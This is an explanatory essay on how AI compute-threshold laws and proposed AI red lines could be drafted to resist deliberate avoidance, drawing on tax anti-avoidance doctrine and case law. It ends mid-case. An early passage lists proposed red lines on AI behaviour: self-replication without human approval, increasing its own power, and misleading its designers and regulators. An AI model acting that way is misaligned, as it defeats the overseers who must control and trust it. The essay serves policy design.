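# Drafting AI red lines that resist deliberate avoidance: lessons from tax law

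## What is an AI red line, and how does lawful avoidance differ from breaking it?

An AI red line is a legal limit on what AI developers may build or do, or a threshold above which strict duties apply. Legislators in Europe and the United States have enacted several since 2024, and scientists and campaigners are asking for more, including some that would apply worldwide. Any red line gives developers a reason to rearrange their work so that they comply with the wording of the law but defeat its purpose. Tax authorities have dealt with such avoidance for about ninety years, so their remedies are the obvious place for drafters of AI law to look.

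Suppose a law imposes strict safety duties on any model whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company plans to train a language model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on 40 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations as six times the parameters times the tokens, which gives 1.2 × 10^26. After the company's lawyers object, its engineers cut the text to 32 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations. They then train the model on a further trillion tokens of answers from a stronger model that another firm sells access to. This technique, called distillation, adds 3 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 9.9 × 10^25, and in this example it makes up for the ability lost by cutting the text. The company has lied to nobody and broken no rule, but it has the kind of model the legislators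 were worried about, and the safety duties don't apply to it.

### Prohibitions and triggers

Campaigners mostly use "red line" to mean a prohibition. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil society campaign that began at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, define red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Some of their examples are uses of AI, such as social scoring, mass surveillance and delegating nuclear launch authority to it. Others are behaviours of the systems themselves, such as replicating without explicit human authorisation. The organisers endorse none of these examples and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. More than 300 prominent figures have signed the call, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award in computing. The signatories want governments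 to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. In describing progress so far, the organisers list workshops and talks with diplomats from over twenty countries, but no agreement.

Eighteen months earlier, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) had drawn up a shorter list. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about any of this. The scientists also asked governments to register models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds". Crossing such a threshold is allowed, unlike crossing a red line, but it triggers duties. The thresholds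 in the AI statutes discussed below all work this way.

Both sorts of line need precise wording to be enforceable. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of a council on AI ask for prohibited behaviour to be "well-defined and measurable", but concede that advice on weapons of mass destruction is not, because what counts as effective advice depends on the intent and knowledge of the person asking. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests marking out what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area in between. This is easier for self-replication than for "power-seeking", since an assistant that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless job is arguably seeking power too. However,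 a developer that can test whether its system will cross a precisely worded line can also work out how close to the line it may go.

### The lines drawn in training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. AI laws count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. This is a total, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, running without pause, would reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days. New York's limit covers "integer or floating-point operations", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a developer can't avoid it by switching to integer arithmetic.

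Three American states, first California and then New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on frontier AI (the most powerful models). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York amended its act in March 2026 to follow California's closely, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, 2026; Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

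| Law | Compute line | Position in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties on general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025 | Articles 51 and 113 of the Act |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Cooley |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Davis Polk |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine |

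The company in the example would therefore be below the three American lines but above the European one, if it sells in Europe. A company above the line in a state law is a "frontier developer". In New York, the term also covers anyone who has begun training and intends to use that much compute, according to the statutory text on the State Senate's site. A bill analysis by the California State Assembly says that California's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while a developer that reaches only the compute line has to publish a high-level transparency report. A company could therefore try to limit its revenue as well as its compute.

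### Evasion, avoidance and "avoision"

Evasion means breaking a rule, usually with concealment or false statements. The company would be evading if it carried out the full run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and reported 9.6 × 10^25. Avoidance means arranging one's affairs to stay within the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. The Oxford English Dictionary, as quoted in The Spectator Australia's *Tax avoidance* (2023), defines avoidance as reducing a tax bill "within the law" and evasion as reducing it "by misstatement of income or other illegal means".

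That boundary is imprecise. Some behaviour lowers a tax bill without being avoidance. A person who saves income tax by paying into a pension fund is doing what the legislature encouraged, so Tax Research UK's *The distinction between tax evasion and tax avoidance is essential* (2020) does not count this as avoidance. Likewise, an AI developer is not avoiding a red line if it trains a smaller model because a smaller model will do the job. On the other side, Turner (2019), in *What is Tax Avoidance?*, calls it a common misconception that all avoidance is legal. Private Client Tax's *Tax Avoidance* recounts how British ministers called one family of pay schemes "illegal", although the tax authority had claimed only that the schemes did not reduce anyone's tax. When a scheme fails in this way, the taxpayer still owes the tax and the authority collects it. AI law has no equally convenient remedy,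 because a required safety test does much less good after a model's release than before it.

For some conduct, nobody can say confidently which side it falls on until a court has ruled. The legal scholar Leo Katz called it "avoision" in a 1996 book, and Kirkus Reviews' *Ill-Gotten Gains* quotes the description: acts "hovering in the limbo between legitimate avoidance and illegitimate evasion". The word dates from at least 1979, when the Institute of Economic Affairs published *Tax avoision*, although Pollman (2019) credits Katz with it in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*.

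In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) apply the term "avoision" to the EU AI Act and narrow it to conduct that complies with the letter of the Act, runs contrary to its intent and is economically rational compared with compliance. This is close to what tax lawyers call avoidance. In one of their hypothetical cases, a firm adds a human reviewer to an automated system to argue that the system lacks autonomy and falls outside the Act's definition, even though people tend to over-rely on a machine's recommendations. They cite a precedent from agriculture. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to obtain crops with similar qualities that did not meet the legal definition. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act itself, but they were writing before the duties on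 general-purpose models applied. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence either way, and their taxonomy is best read as a forecast.

### Fleischer's account of regulatory arbitrage

The best-known account of why companies behave like this is the tax scholar Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010). It describes parties who find that the law's treatment of a deal does not match what the deal does economically, and who rearrange it to reduce their regulatory burden "without unduly altering the underlying economics". Pollman repeats Fleischer's example of a company that would run best incorporated in Delaware, where the law keeps down the costs of managers pursuing their own interests, but which incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. The business is the same in either place. Restructuring is rational whenever it saves more in regulatory costs than it adds in transaction costs.

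For the company in the example, R is the cost of the safety duties, including any delay they cause, and T is the cost of the detour through distillation. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the EU Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Fines under the Act can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. They point out that costs and fines of this size encourage a firm to avoid the Act's requirements while complying with its letter. The fines make evasion expensive but don't change the cost of avoidance.

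Arbitrage can exploit a difference between places or between categories, and Pollman gives technology examples of both. Before the EU's data protection regulation took effect, Facebook changed its terms to move responsibility for 1.5 billion users' data from its Irish office to its American headquarters, where privacy law was laxer. Pandora, an internet radio company, bought a terrestrial radio station to reclassify itself and pay lower music royalties. A developer that moves a training run abroad is doing what Facebook did, and one that trims a model to stay under the 10^26 threshold is closer to Pandora.

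If R so often exceeds T, there ought to be more arbitrage than there is. Fleischer explains the shortfall by five constraints: legal rules against avoidance, transaction costs, professional reputation, ethics and politics. He thinks the professional and ethical ones may be "almost trivial" in practice. Pollman adds social licence, the public's willingness to tolerate a business, and gives the ride-hailing company Uber as an example. London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence in 2017, partly over Greyball, a software tool that had shown a fake version of the app to officials investigating the company in other jurisdictions. Uber won the licence back in 2018, for a shorter term than normal, after accepting new oversight. Pollman notes that social licence constrains a business only where the public can see what it is doing. Londoners could see Uber's cars, but hardly anyone outside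 a laboratory can count the operations in a training run, so AI regulation probably has to rely more on the legal constraints.

The incentive is also unlikely to fade. When traders exploit a price difference between two markets, their buying and selling closes it. But in regulatory arbitrage, Frank Partnoy argues in *The Law of Two Prices* (2019), two economically equivalent transactions can keep different prices for as long as the law treats them differently.

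### Whether better drafting could close every gap

Some scholars think careful drafting would be enough to prevent avoidance. Pollman quotes Jordan Barry's view that arbitrage disappears once legal rules accurately track the economic substance of transactions. Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, claim to prove that this is impossible. They model a legal system as a function that picks out the legal options from any set a person faces. The system is manipulable if someone can make a forbidden option legal by adding or removing another option. Building on a result by the economist Amartya Sen, they show that a system is immune to manipulation only if the legal options are always the highest-ranked ones available under a single ranking.

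Ordinary law has no such ranking, and their example is duress. A man who must either help rob a bank or suffer severe pain may lawfully do either. He may also choose between suffering the pain and losing a manuscript he has written, since only he is affected. On a single ranking, the robbery would tie with the pain and the pain with losing the manuscript, so the robbery would also tie with losing the manuscript. Yet the law does not allow him to help rob a bank just to save the manuscript.

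An AI law could have the same weakness. For example, it might let a developer release an untested model in an emergency if no tested model can do the work. A developer that deliberately left all its models untested would have no tested alternative in an emergency, so it could legally make a release that the law otherwise forbids.

The theorem shows that such moves exist in any reasonable legal system, but it doesn't show how many there are or what they cost, and cost is what matters in Fleischer's account. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, objects that "regulatory arbitrage" has become a catch-all for legal avoidance in every period, and that such broad use encourages a fatalist view of regulation as futile. The objection seems fair here, because a drafter who cannot eliminate these moves can still raise their cost, T.

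### Gaps that nobody aimed for

A laboratory might train a specialised biology model with 10^24 operations because the work needs no more, then find that the model can help someone design a pathogen. Every threshold in the table is far above 10^24. As with the company that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25, a dangerous model falls below the threshold, but this laboratory was not trying to stay under it. The legislators set a threshold that misses some of the risks they care about. The California Legislature acknowledged this gap in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

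Such gaps also widen when no one is trying to avoid the rule. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that experts at a closed session in London in December 2025 warned that more efficient algorithms may deliver advanced capabilities with much less compute than before. A fixed compute limit would then cover fewer and fewer of the kind of models that prompted it.

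One way to tell deliberate avoidance from an unintended gap is to ask whether the developer would have done the same thing without the line. The biology laboratory would have, but the company's first plan and its lawyers' objection indicate that it would not. Mixed motives make this harder to judge, as when a firm would have used distillation anyway to save money but also welcomes falling below the threshold. Katz (2010), in *A Theory of Loopholes*, gives another reason to separate the two. Loopholes are usually explained by practical constraints that make laws too broad or too narrow for their purpose, but he argues that most have nothing to do with this. If he is right, a legislature could redraw its line to cover the biology laboratory and still do little to stop the company.

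### Rules, standards and anti-avoidance clauses

A bright-line rule is fixed in advance, and anyone can check compliance by measurement. Under the 10^26-operation limit, for example, a company can calculate before it starts how many operations it will use and how many more the limit allows. With a standard, such as a duty of reasonable care, a court or regulator decides case by case, after the act, what was required. A standard has no exact threshold that a company can stop just short of, but this also means the company can't be certain it has complied. Under a purpose-based standard, the court or regulator asks whether the conduct defeats the law's purpose.

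Anti-avoidance rules usually supplement other rules. A general anti-avoidance rule, or GAAR, lets an authority cancel the benefit of any arrangement that abuses the law, whatever its form. In tax law that benefit is money, while under an AI law it would be freedom from the safety duties. The authority would cancel it by treating the company's model as if it had crossed the 10^26 threshold.

A targeted anti-avoidance rule applies to one provision or one known scheme. For example, a clause could add some of the stronger model's training compute to the count for any model distilled from it. That clause would cover the company as long as it used distillation. If the engineers found another way around the line, only a general anti-avoidance rule would still apply. Neither kind of rule would apply to the biology laboratory, because it did not arrange its work to avoid the line.

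## How did courts learn to see through tax schemes?

In the United States and Britain, judges were defeating tax schemes decades before either legislature wrote a general rule against them. They did this by interpreting ordinary tax statutes, without any special power, though critics still dispute whether what they did was really interpretation.

### Gregory v. Helvering

The American doctrine begins with the Supreme Court's decision in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in the Monitor Securities Corporation. The shares had risen in value and she wanted the profit. If United Mortgage had sold them, it would have paid tax on the gain, and Gregory would have paid a surtax when she took the proceeds as a dividend.

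Instead, on 18 September, she formed the Averill Corporation in Delaware. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its shares to Gregory. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, which had done no other business, and received the Monitor shares. She sold them immediately for $133,333.33, deducted $57,325.45 as their cost, and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88 and no dividend.

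The scheme relied on an exemption for corporate reorganisations. Under the Revenue Act of 1928, shareholders owed no tax on stock they received "in pursuance of a plan of reorganization". The act defined a reorganisation as a company's transfer of all or part of its assets to another company, provided that the first company or its stockholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. The scheme met every element of this definition, because United Mortgage had transferred part of its assets to another company and its only stockholder, Gregory, controlled that company immediately afterwards.

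The Board of Tax Appeals found for her, reasoning that Congress had drafted the act in such detail that judges had little room to infer anything more. A federal appeals court reversed that decision. Learned Hand (1934), writing for the court in *Helvering v. Gregory*, accepted that anyone may arrange his affairs to keep his taxes low, and that this motive does not forfeit an exemption. But a sentence can mean more than its separate words, he wrote, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress had exempted reorganisations so that tax would not stop businesses from merging or dividing, and it assumed they would do so for business reasons. The Supreme Court agreed. Leaving Gregory's motive aside, the justices asked whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended" and concluded that she had merely moved some shares to herself.

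Hand disagreed with the tax commissioner, who had treated the transfers as if they had never happened. Averill was a real company and the shares really changed hands, but this was not what Congress meant by a "reorganization". Similarly, the AI company that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations performed exactly the operations it reported. However, judges can interpret the word "reorganization", while 9.9 × 10^25 is less than 10^26 on any interpretation. To catch the company, a court would have to interpret some other part of the law, such as which operations count as training the model.

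A court that reads a law by its purpose also has to identify the purpose correctly. The legal scholar Polito (2014) argues that Hand's ruling in *Helvering v. Gregory* assumed that the United States normally taxed corporate profits twice, once in the company and again in the shareholder's hands. Without that assumption, Polito thinks, Hand had no justification for creating a business-purpose requirement. Judges could also disagree about the purpose of an AI law. One might think a compute threshold exists to catch dangerous models, and another that it exists to exempt smaller developers.

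### Step transactions and economic substance

Later courts drew two overlapping doctrines from *Gregory*. Under the step transaction doctrine, a court treats a series of formally separate steps as one transaction and taxes the overall result. Judge Jones (2025) recounts an early example, from 1945, in the US Tax Court ruling *Patel v. Commissioner*. A company had negotiated the sale of an asset. To escape a large corporate tax, it gave the asset to its two shareholders as a dividend, and they sold it to the same buyer. The Supreme Court disregarded the transfer to the shareholders and treated the sale as the company's.

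American judges have used three tests to decide when to merge steps. Under the narrowest, the binding-commitment test, a court merges them only if the taxpayer was legally bound to take the later steps when it took the first. A well-advised taxpayer can avoid this by signing nothing in advance. Under the interdependence test, a court asks whether the early steps would have been pointless without the later ones. Under the end-result test, it asks whether the taxpayer intended all along to reach the final position. If a developer split one training run into two, with no contract to carry out the second, a court would not merge the runs under the binding-commitment test but might under the other two.

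Under the economic substance doctrine, courts disregard a transaction that changes nothing meaningful apart from the tax. In *Knetsch* (1960), a man borrowed money to buy annuity bonds and deducted the interest. The Supreme Court refused the deduction because he stood to gain nothing of substance beyond it. In *Frank Lyon* (1978), the Court upheld a deal in which a company bought a bank's new headquarters and leased it back to the bank. Banking rules had obstructed the bank's own plan to finance the building, and the deal had substance partly because it was compelled or encouraged by "business or regulatory realities" (quoted in Jones).

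So one body of regulation shaped the deal, and this gave it the substance it needed under another. Anyone copying the doctrine into AI law would have to rule out savings from lighter safety duties as a business reason. Otherwise, a developer could use those savings to justify its scheme.

### Section 7701(o) and its penalties

By the 2000s the federal appeals courts disagreed about what the economic substance doctrine required a taxpayer to show. Some required both a real economic effect and a purpose other than tax, some accepted either, and others weighed a range of factors. Congress settled this in 2010 with section 7701(o) of the Internal Revenue Code. Where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction has economic substance only if it changes the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way" and the taxpayer has "a substantial purpose" for entering into it. Federal income tax effects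 do not count toward either requirement. Because Congress joined the requirements with "and", a transaction that fails one lacks economic substance even if it meets the other.

*Patel* illustrates both requirements. Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, set up two small insurance companies. His medical businesses bought policies from them and deducted the premiums. Under a concession for small insurers, the insurers owed tax only on their investment income, as long as their yearly premiums stayed within $1.2 million (later $2.2 million). Patel's assistant emailed to ask "what the max is that we can pay into the captive". Over four years, the medical businesses paid the two insurers just over $4.5 million. The businesses also kept buying commercial insurance, much of it against the same risks, for between $68,000 and $106,000 a year.

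More than half of the premiums went into a pool run by another company, and much of that money came back within a year. Jones held that the arrangement had not meaningfully changed the Patels' economic position, which was enough to defeat it. Jones also held that the Patels had no substantial purpose apart from tax.

Patel had aimed at a legal limit, much as the AI company did, but he lost because there was so little real insurance behind the payments. The AI company ends up with a working model that it can sell, so its position has changed whatever the law says about compute. It had an obvious commercial reason to train a model, but its reason for replacing 8 trillion tokens of text with distillation was to stay under the line. Whether it also has a substantial purpose therefore depends on which of these the court treats as the transaction. A drafter who borrows the two requirements without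 defining the transaction will leave the hardest cases open.

Congress set the penalty for transactions that lack economic substance at 20% of the underpaid tax, rising to 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. Taxpayers can contest other penalties by pleading reasonable cause and good faith, often by showing that they relied on a competent adviser. That defence is unavailable here, so a favourable letter from a law firm gives no protection. On Jones's figures, the Patels understated their 2014 tax by $484,420. At 40% the penalty is about $194,000, and adequate disclosure would have halved it. To qualify, the return would have had to contain more than "a clue that would intrigue the likes of Sherlock Holmes". Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports that the Tax Court has since imposed the 40% rate on the owner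 of a metal-coating business over another insurance scheme.

Without a penalty, a taxpayer whose scheme fails pays only the tax it already owed, plus interest, so it has little to lose by trying. The American penalty makes failed schemes expensive, and its lower rate for disclosed schemes gives taxpayers a reason to report their riskiest ones.

### The dispute over when the doctrine is relevant

Congress did not define "relevant". It told courts to decide relevance "in the same manner as if this subsection had never been enacted", although courts had not used the word before 2010. In *Patel*, all the participating judges agreed that relevance is a separate question from the two requirements, because otherwise the word would add nothing. To decide whether the doctrine was relevant, Jones looked for precedents with similar facts and found a 1995 ruling on a company's thinly funded insurance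 subsidiary in Bermuda.

Five months later, the Tenth Circuit decided a harder case, *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). Congress had rewritten the international tax rules in December 2017. By June 2018, Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, was studying what it and its advisers called a "last day of year rule/mismatch". If no American shareholder owned a foreign subsidiary on the last day of the tax year, the subsidiary's earnings could escape American tax but still support a deduction.

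Liberty Global went through sixteen versions of a plan called Project Soy and carried it out over four days that December. Three steps among related companies created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper for a Belgian subsidiary. In the fourth step, an affiliate sold the subsidiary to Liberty Global's British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. The paper earnings allowed Liberty Global to treat the gain as a dividend and deduct all of it. The company later sued for a refund of almost $110 million.

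The Treasury had issued a retroactive regulation to close the gap. A district judge struck it down because the Treasury had not first notified the public and given them a chance to comment, so the government relied on section 7701(o) instead. Liberty Global conceded that the first three steps failed both requirements. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant, because the steps were basic business choices, such as how to organise and finance a company.

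Two of the three appeal judges disagreed. They held that the economic substance doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to obtain a benefit Congress did not intend. They also judged Project Soy as a whole, because section 7701(o) defines a transaction to include a series of transactions. They reasoned that if one ordinary step could protect an entire plan, advisers would soon put one in every plan. AI law will need a similar provision, because almost any scheme to avoid a compute limit will include some ordinary engineering.

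The majority called the argument over a separate relevance test a "red herring" in this case. In August 2026 the Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the appeal, with three of the twelve participating judges dissenting. Judge Allison Eid, who wrote both dissents, cited *Patel*, but it supports only half of her position. Jones agreed that relevance is a separate question but left courts flexibility in how they answer it, while Eid would confine the doctrine to tax provisions whose wording turns on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive.

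Commentators disagree about the result. Federal Tax Procedure's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) defends the majority, while Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms district court* finds that the ruling gives too little guidance and is in tension with *Patel*. The US Supreme Court has not resolved the question. The Tax Court follows the law of the appeals court that would hear the appeal, so the answer may come to depend on where a taxpayer lives.

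### The British line from Westminster to Rossendale

British judges at first sided with the taxpayer. The Duke of Westminster could not deduct his gardener's wages from his taxable income, but he could deduct annual payments made under a deed. He therefore signed a deed promising the gardener a yearly sum, on the understanding that the gardener would keep working and not claim full wages on top. In 1935 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the deed was genuine and that its legal form determined the duke's tax. Lord Tomlin said that every man may order his affairs to reduce his tax, much as Hand had written a year earlier before ruling against Gregory.

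The House of Lords changed course in *Ramsay* (1981). A company that had made a taxable gain on a farm bought a ready-made scheme designed to produce a tax-free gain and a matching deductible loss. The Lords considered the scheme as a whole, rather than step by step, and found that it had produced neither a gain nor a loss.

For a time, lawyers read *Ramsay* as giving courts a special power to strike out any step without a commercial purpose. In *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance v Mawson* (2004), the Lords explained that *Ramsay* was an application of ordinary statutory interpretation. Under the test they adopted from *Arrowtown*, a 2003 Hong Kong judgment, courts decide whether the provisions, "construed purposively, were intended to apply to the transaction, viewed realistically". The taxpayer in *Mawson*, a Barclays subsidiary, had bought a gas pipeline, leased it back to the Irish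 seller and claimed the tax allowance for buying equipment. It won, although most of the money travelled in a circle back to the bank, because the allowance depended on whether the lessor had spent money on equipment for its trade, and it had.

Of these cases, *Arrowtown* is the most like a compute limit, because it involved a numerical threshold. Hong Kong waived stamp duty on transfers between companies linked by at least 90% of their issued share capital. The taxpayer reached 90% by issuing non-voting shares that served no commercial purpose. The court read "issued share capital" as capital issued for a commercial purpose, so those shares did not count. A court could likewise keep a training compute threshold fixed and interpret what counts towards it, if the statute's definition included words it could interpret this way.

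The most recent leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Hurstwood Properties (A) Ltd and others v Rossendale Borough Council and another* (2021), a test case for 55 others. In England, the "owner" of an empty commercial building owes a local tax on it, and the statute defines the owner as the person entitled to possession. Local Government Lawyer's *Local authorities win £10m+ Supreme Court battle over business rates* describes how landlords granted short leases to shell companies, which then became the "owners". The shells were later dissolved or put into liquidation, so the councils could not collect. The justices held that the owner must have a real and practical entitlement to possession, which the shells lacked. CMS's *Uncertain future for rates mitigation schemes following Supreme Court judgment in Rossendale* explains that the court decided only whether the councils had an arguable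 claim, leaving the landlords' final liability for trial.

In December 2025 the Court of Appeal returned to the scope of that ruling in *R (Emeraldshaw Limited) v Sheffield Magistrates' Court*, where Judge Holgate (2025) treated it as the central issue. Casemine's *Commentary on Emeraldshaw Ltd* reports that the court applied the "real and practical" test to the word "owner" generally, beyond the schemes in *Rossendale*. When a court defeats a scheme by reinterpreting a word, the new meaning also applies to people who had no scheme.

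The British approach is also easier to apply outside tax than the American one. Section 7701(o) covers only income tax, while British judges have cited the UK Supreme Court's reasoning in *Rossendale* as a general principle for reading statutes. They also don't need to establish what the taxpayer was trying to achieve, unless the statute makes motive relevant. A British court could therefore apply the method to an AI statute without new legislation authorising it, but only if the statute's wording could bear the broader meaning.

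### The case for holding legislators to their words

The strongest judicial attack on this approach is *Summa Holdings* (2017), from the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court. Congress had created the domestic international sales corporation (DISC), a type of company, to lower exporters' taxes. It had separately created Roth accounts, retirement accounts whose investments grow tax-free, and capped contributions at a few thousand dollars a year. The Benenson family's export business paid commissions to a DISC, whose dividends passed through a holding company to two sons' Roth accounts. About $5.18 million reached the accounts, according to Midpage's *Summa Holdings v. Comm'r*, and by 2008 each held more than $3 million. The tax authority reclassified the money as dividends to the shareholders followed by excessive contributions to the accounts.

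The Benenson family won. According to *Sixth Circuit Reverses Tax Court Decision on DISC Commissions*, Judge Sutton began with the emperor Caligula, who posted his tax laws so high and in such small print that nobody could read them. The Benensons had read the law and complied with its printed words, and Sutton thought they were entitled to rely on them. He allowed some role for statutory purpose but insisted that it "must be grounded in text" (quoted in Tax Controversy 360's *Sixth Circuit Sets Limits on the Application of the Substance-Over-Form Doctrine*, 2017). Congress had designed both the DISC and the Roth account to reduce tax, so the tax authority could not defeat them by appealing to a general purpose of raising revenue.

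Sutton also argued that legislators have less reason to draft well if judges repair bad drafting. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Sixth Circuit Panel Finds IRS Cannot Use Substance Over Form to Recharacterize* quotes him as saying that courts closing the gaps in a complicated code are "rewarding Congress's creation" of it.

Eid's dissent in *Liberty Global* also argues that a test based on what Congress intended gives the government "a blank check" against any transaction it dislikes, because the tax code pursues many aims besides revenue. She also found the government's position inconsistent. It called the Project Soy earnings artificial when the sale happened on 28 December, but admitted it would have taxed them if the sale had happened on the last day of the year.

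The penalties make the problem of notice more serious. The American Forest & Paper Association, a trade body, argued in a brief summarised by Conventus Law that taxpayers who rely on the tax code in good faith could face strict penalties under a doctrine so uncertain that they cannot know in advance how to comply.

The Tenth Circuit replied that courts have disregarded literal compliance since *Gregory* and that Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 2010. The majority also accepted that Congress drafts tax rules with meaningful transactions in mind, and quoted a House committee's view that no set of rules can anticipate every transaction someone might devise. Congress can explicitly reward a transaction with no substance when it wants to, as the majority thought it had done with the DISC.

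This is a good answer to the objection about notice in *Liberty Global* itself. The company knew that it was exploiting a mismatch, conceded that the steps had no substance, and never argued on appeal that Congress had intended the result. Eid may be right that its earnings were real enough to tax, but that does not explain why untaxed earnings should support a deduction. The majority's treatment of *Summa* is less convincing. Congress had authorised DISCs and Roth accounts, but the Sixth Circuit accepted that Congress might have allowed the two to be combined by oversight and said this made no difference.

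The Tenth Circuit's reply had ninety years of precedent behind it, and AI law has no equivalent. The first developer to lose its exemption under an unwritten doctrine would therefore have a much stronger complaint about fair notice than Liberty Global had, especially if it were also penalized. An American drafter would be unwise to rely on judges to extend *Gregory* to compute limits. A statute that stated its purpose and included an anti-avoidance rule would give developers notice and give courts the textual basis that Sutton demanded.

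## How are general anti-avoidance rules drafted, and where have they failed?

Canada, Britain and Australia have each enacted a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) for tax, which applies even to schemes that comply with every other provision. The three rules have similar parts, but a difference of a few words in one part can decide a case.

### The parts of a general rule

A GAAR must first define what the authority can challenge. In Part 5 of Britain's *Finance Act 2013* this is an "arrangement", which covers any understanding or series of transactions, whether or not it is legally enforceable. *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020), from the British tax authority HMRC, explains that "transaction" might not have covered a step such as converting a limited company into an unlimited one. Officers can examine a whole arrangement or one part of it, so a company can't make its tax motive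 look minor by attaching a scheme to a genuine commercial deal. In *Liberty Global* the American government needed to examine the whole plan, because the company was relying on ordinary business steps within it to protect the rest. A drafter should therefore allow the authority to examine either the whole plan or a part of it.

There must also be a tax benefit, which is identified by comparing the taxpayer's position with an alternative. HMRC uses the transaction that the taxpayer would most likely have carried out without the abusive purpose, even if another would have produced more tax. The Australian tax authority has lost several large cases because of a comparison of this kind.

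A purpose test then excludes most transactions from the rule, because people carry them out for business or family reasons. Until 2024, section 245 of Canada's *Income Tax Act* (1985) protected a transaction arranged "primarily for bona fide purposes other than to obtain the tax benefit". Under the current text, a transaction passes this test only if the benefit was "not one of the main purposes". Suppose a company moves a factory mainly to be near its customers, but also for a tax saving large enough to influence the decision. The move would have passed the old test but fails the new one.

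A taxpayer who fails the purpose test does not automatically lose in either country. Someone who pays into a pension to save tax also has a tax purpose, but the legislature wants people to do this. A separate abuse test distinguishes such payments from abusive schemes, and most of the litigation is about that test.

If the authority wins, it has to undo the benefit. British officers make whatever adjustments are "just and reasonable", and anyone affected then has 12 months to claim matching relief. The Canadian minister can disallow a deduction, allocate income to another person or treat a payment as something other than what the parties called it. The remaining parts are penalties and safeguards for the taxpayer, such as the burden of proof.

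### Canada's abuse test

Canada's Parliament enacted its general anti-avoidance rule, section 245 of the Income Tax Act, in 1988, after years of closing loopholes one at a time. The Supreme Court of Canada recounts in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) how advisers kept finding new loopholes in the increasingly convoluted amendments. Corporate tax revenue in 1985–86 fell $1.2 billion short of the first forecasts, apparently in large part because companies made unexpected use of losses from earlier years.

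A Canadian court asks whether there was a tax benefit, whether the taxpayer arranged the transaction to obtain it, and whether the result abused the provisions involved. The taxpayer has to disprove the benefit and the purpose, while the minister has to prove the abuse.

In *Canada Trustco Mortgage Co. v. Canada* (2005), a scheme with very little commercial risk survived because the court did not find it abusive under the abuse test. A mortgage lender bought trailers for $120 million and leased them back to the seller through an intermediary. It borrowed about $97 million of the price from a bank. The intermediary deposited an amount equal to the loan to cover the rent, and a bond protected the lender's own contribution. The lender deducted $31.2 million of the trailers' cost from its other leasing income for 1997.

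The government argued that the lender had borne no real economic cost, since it had in effect repaid the loan on the day it borrowed the money. The judges unanimously disagreed. The deduction depended on "cost", which in tax law meant the amount paid, and Parliament had referred to economic risk expressly where it wanted risk to count. They added that abuse must be clear, that the taxpayer gets the benefit of any doubt, and that the lack of a commercial purpose does not prove abuse by itself. In a companion case, *Mathew v. Canada*, the Supreme Court of Canada applied the same test and ruled against taxpayers who had bought other people's losses, because the provisions were not meant to let strangers claim those losses.

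*Deans Knight* applied the test to a bright-line rule. Forbes Medi-Tech, a struggling company, had about $90 million of unused losses and other tax deductions but no income to deduct them from. Canadian law lets a company carry its losses forward unless someone has acquired control of it and it has changed its business. "Control" means owning enough shares to elect most of the board.

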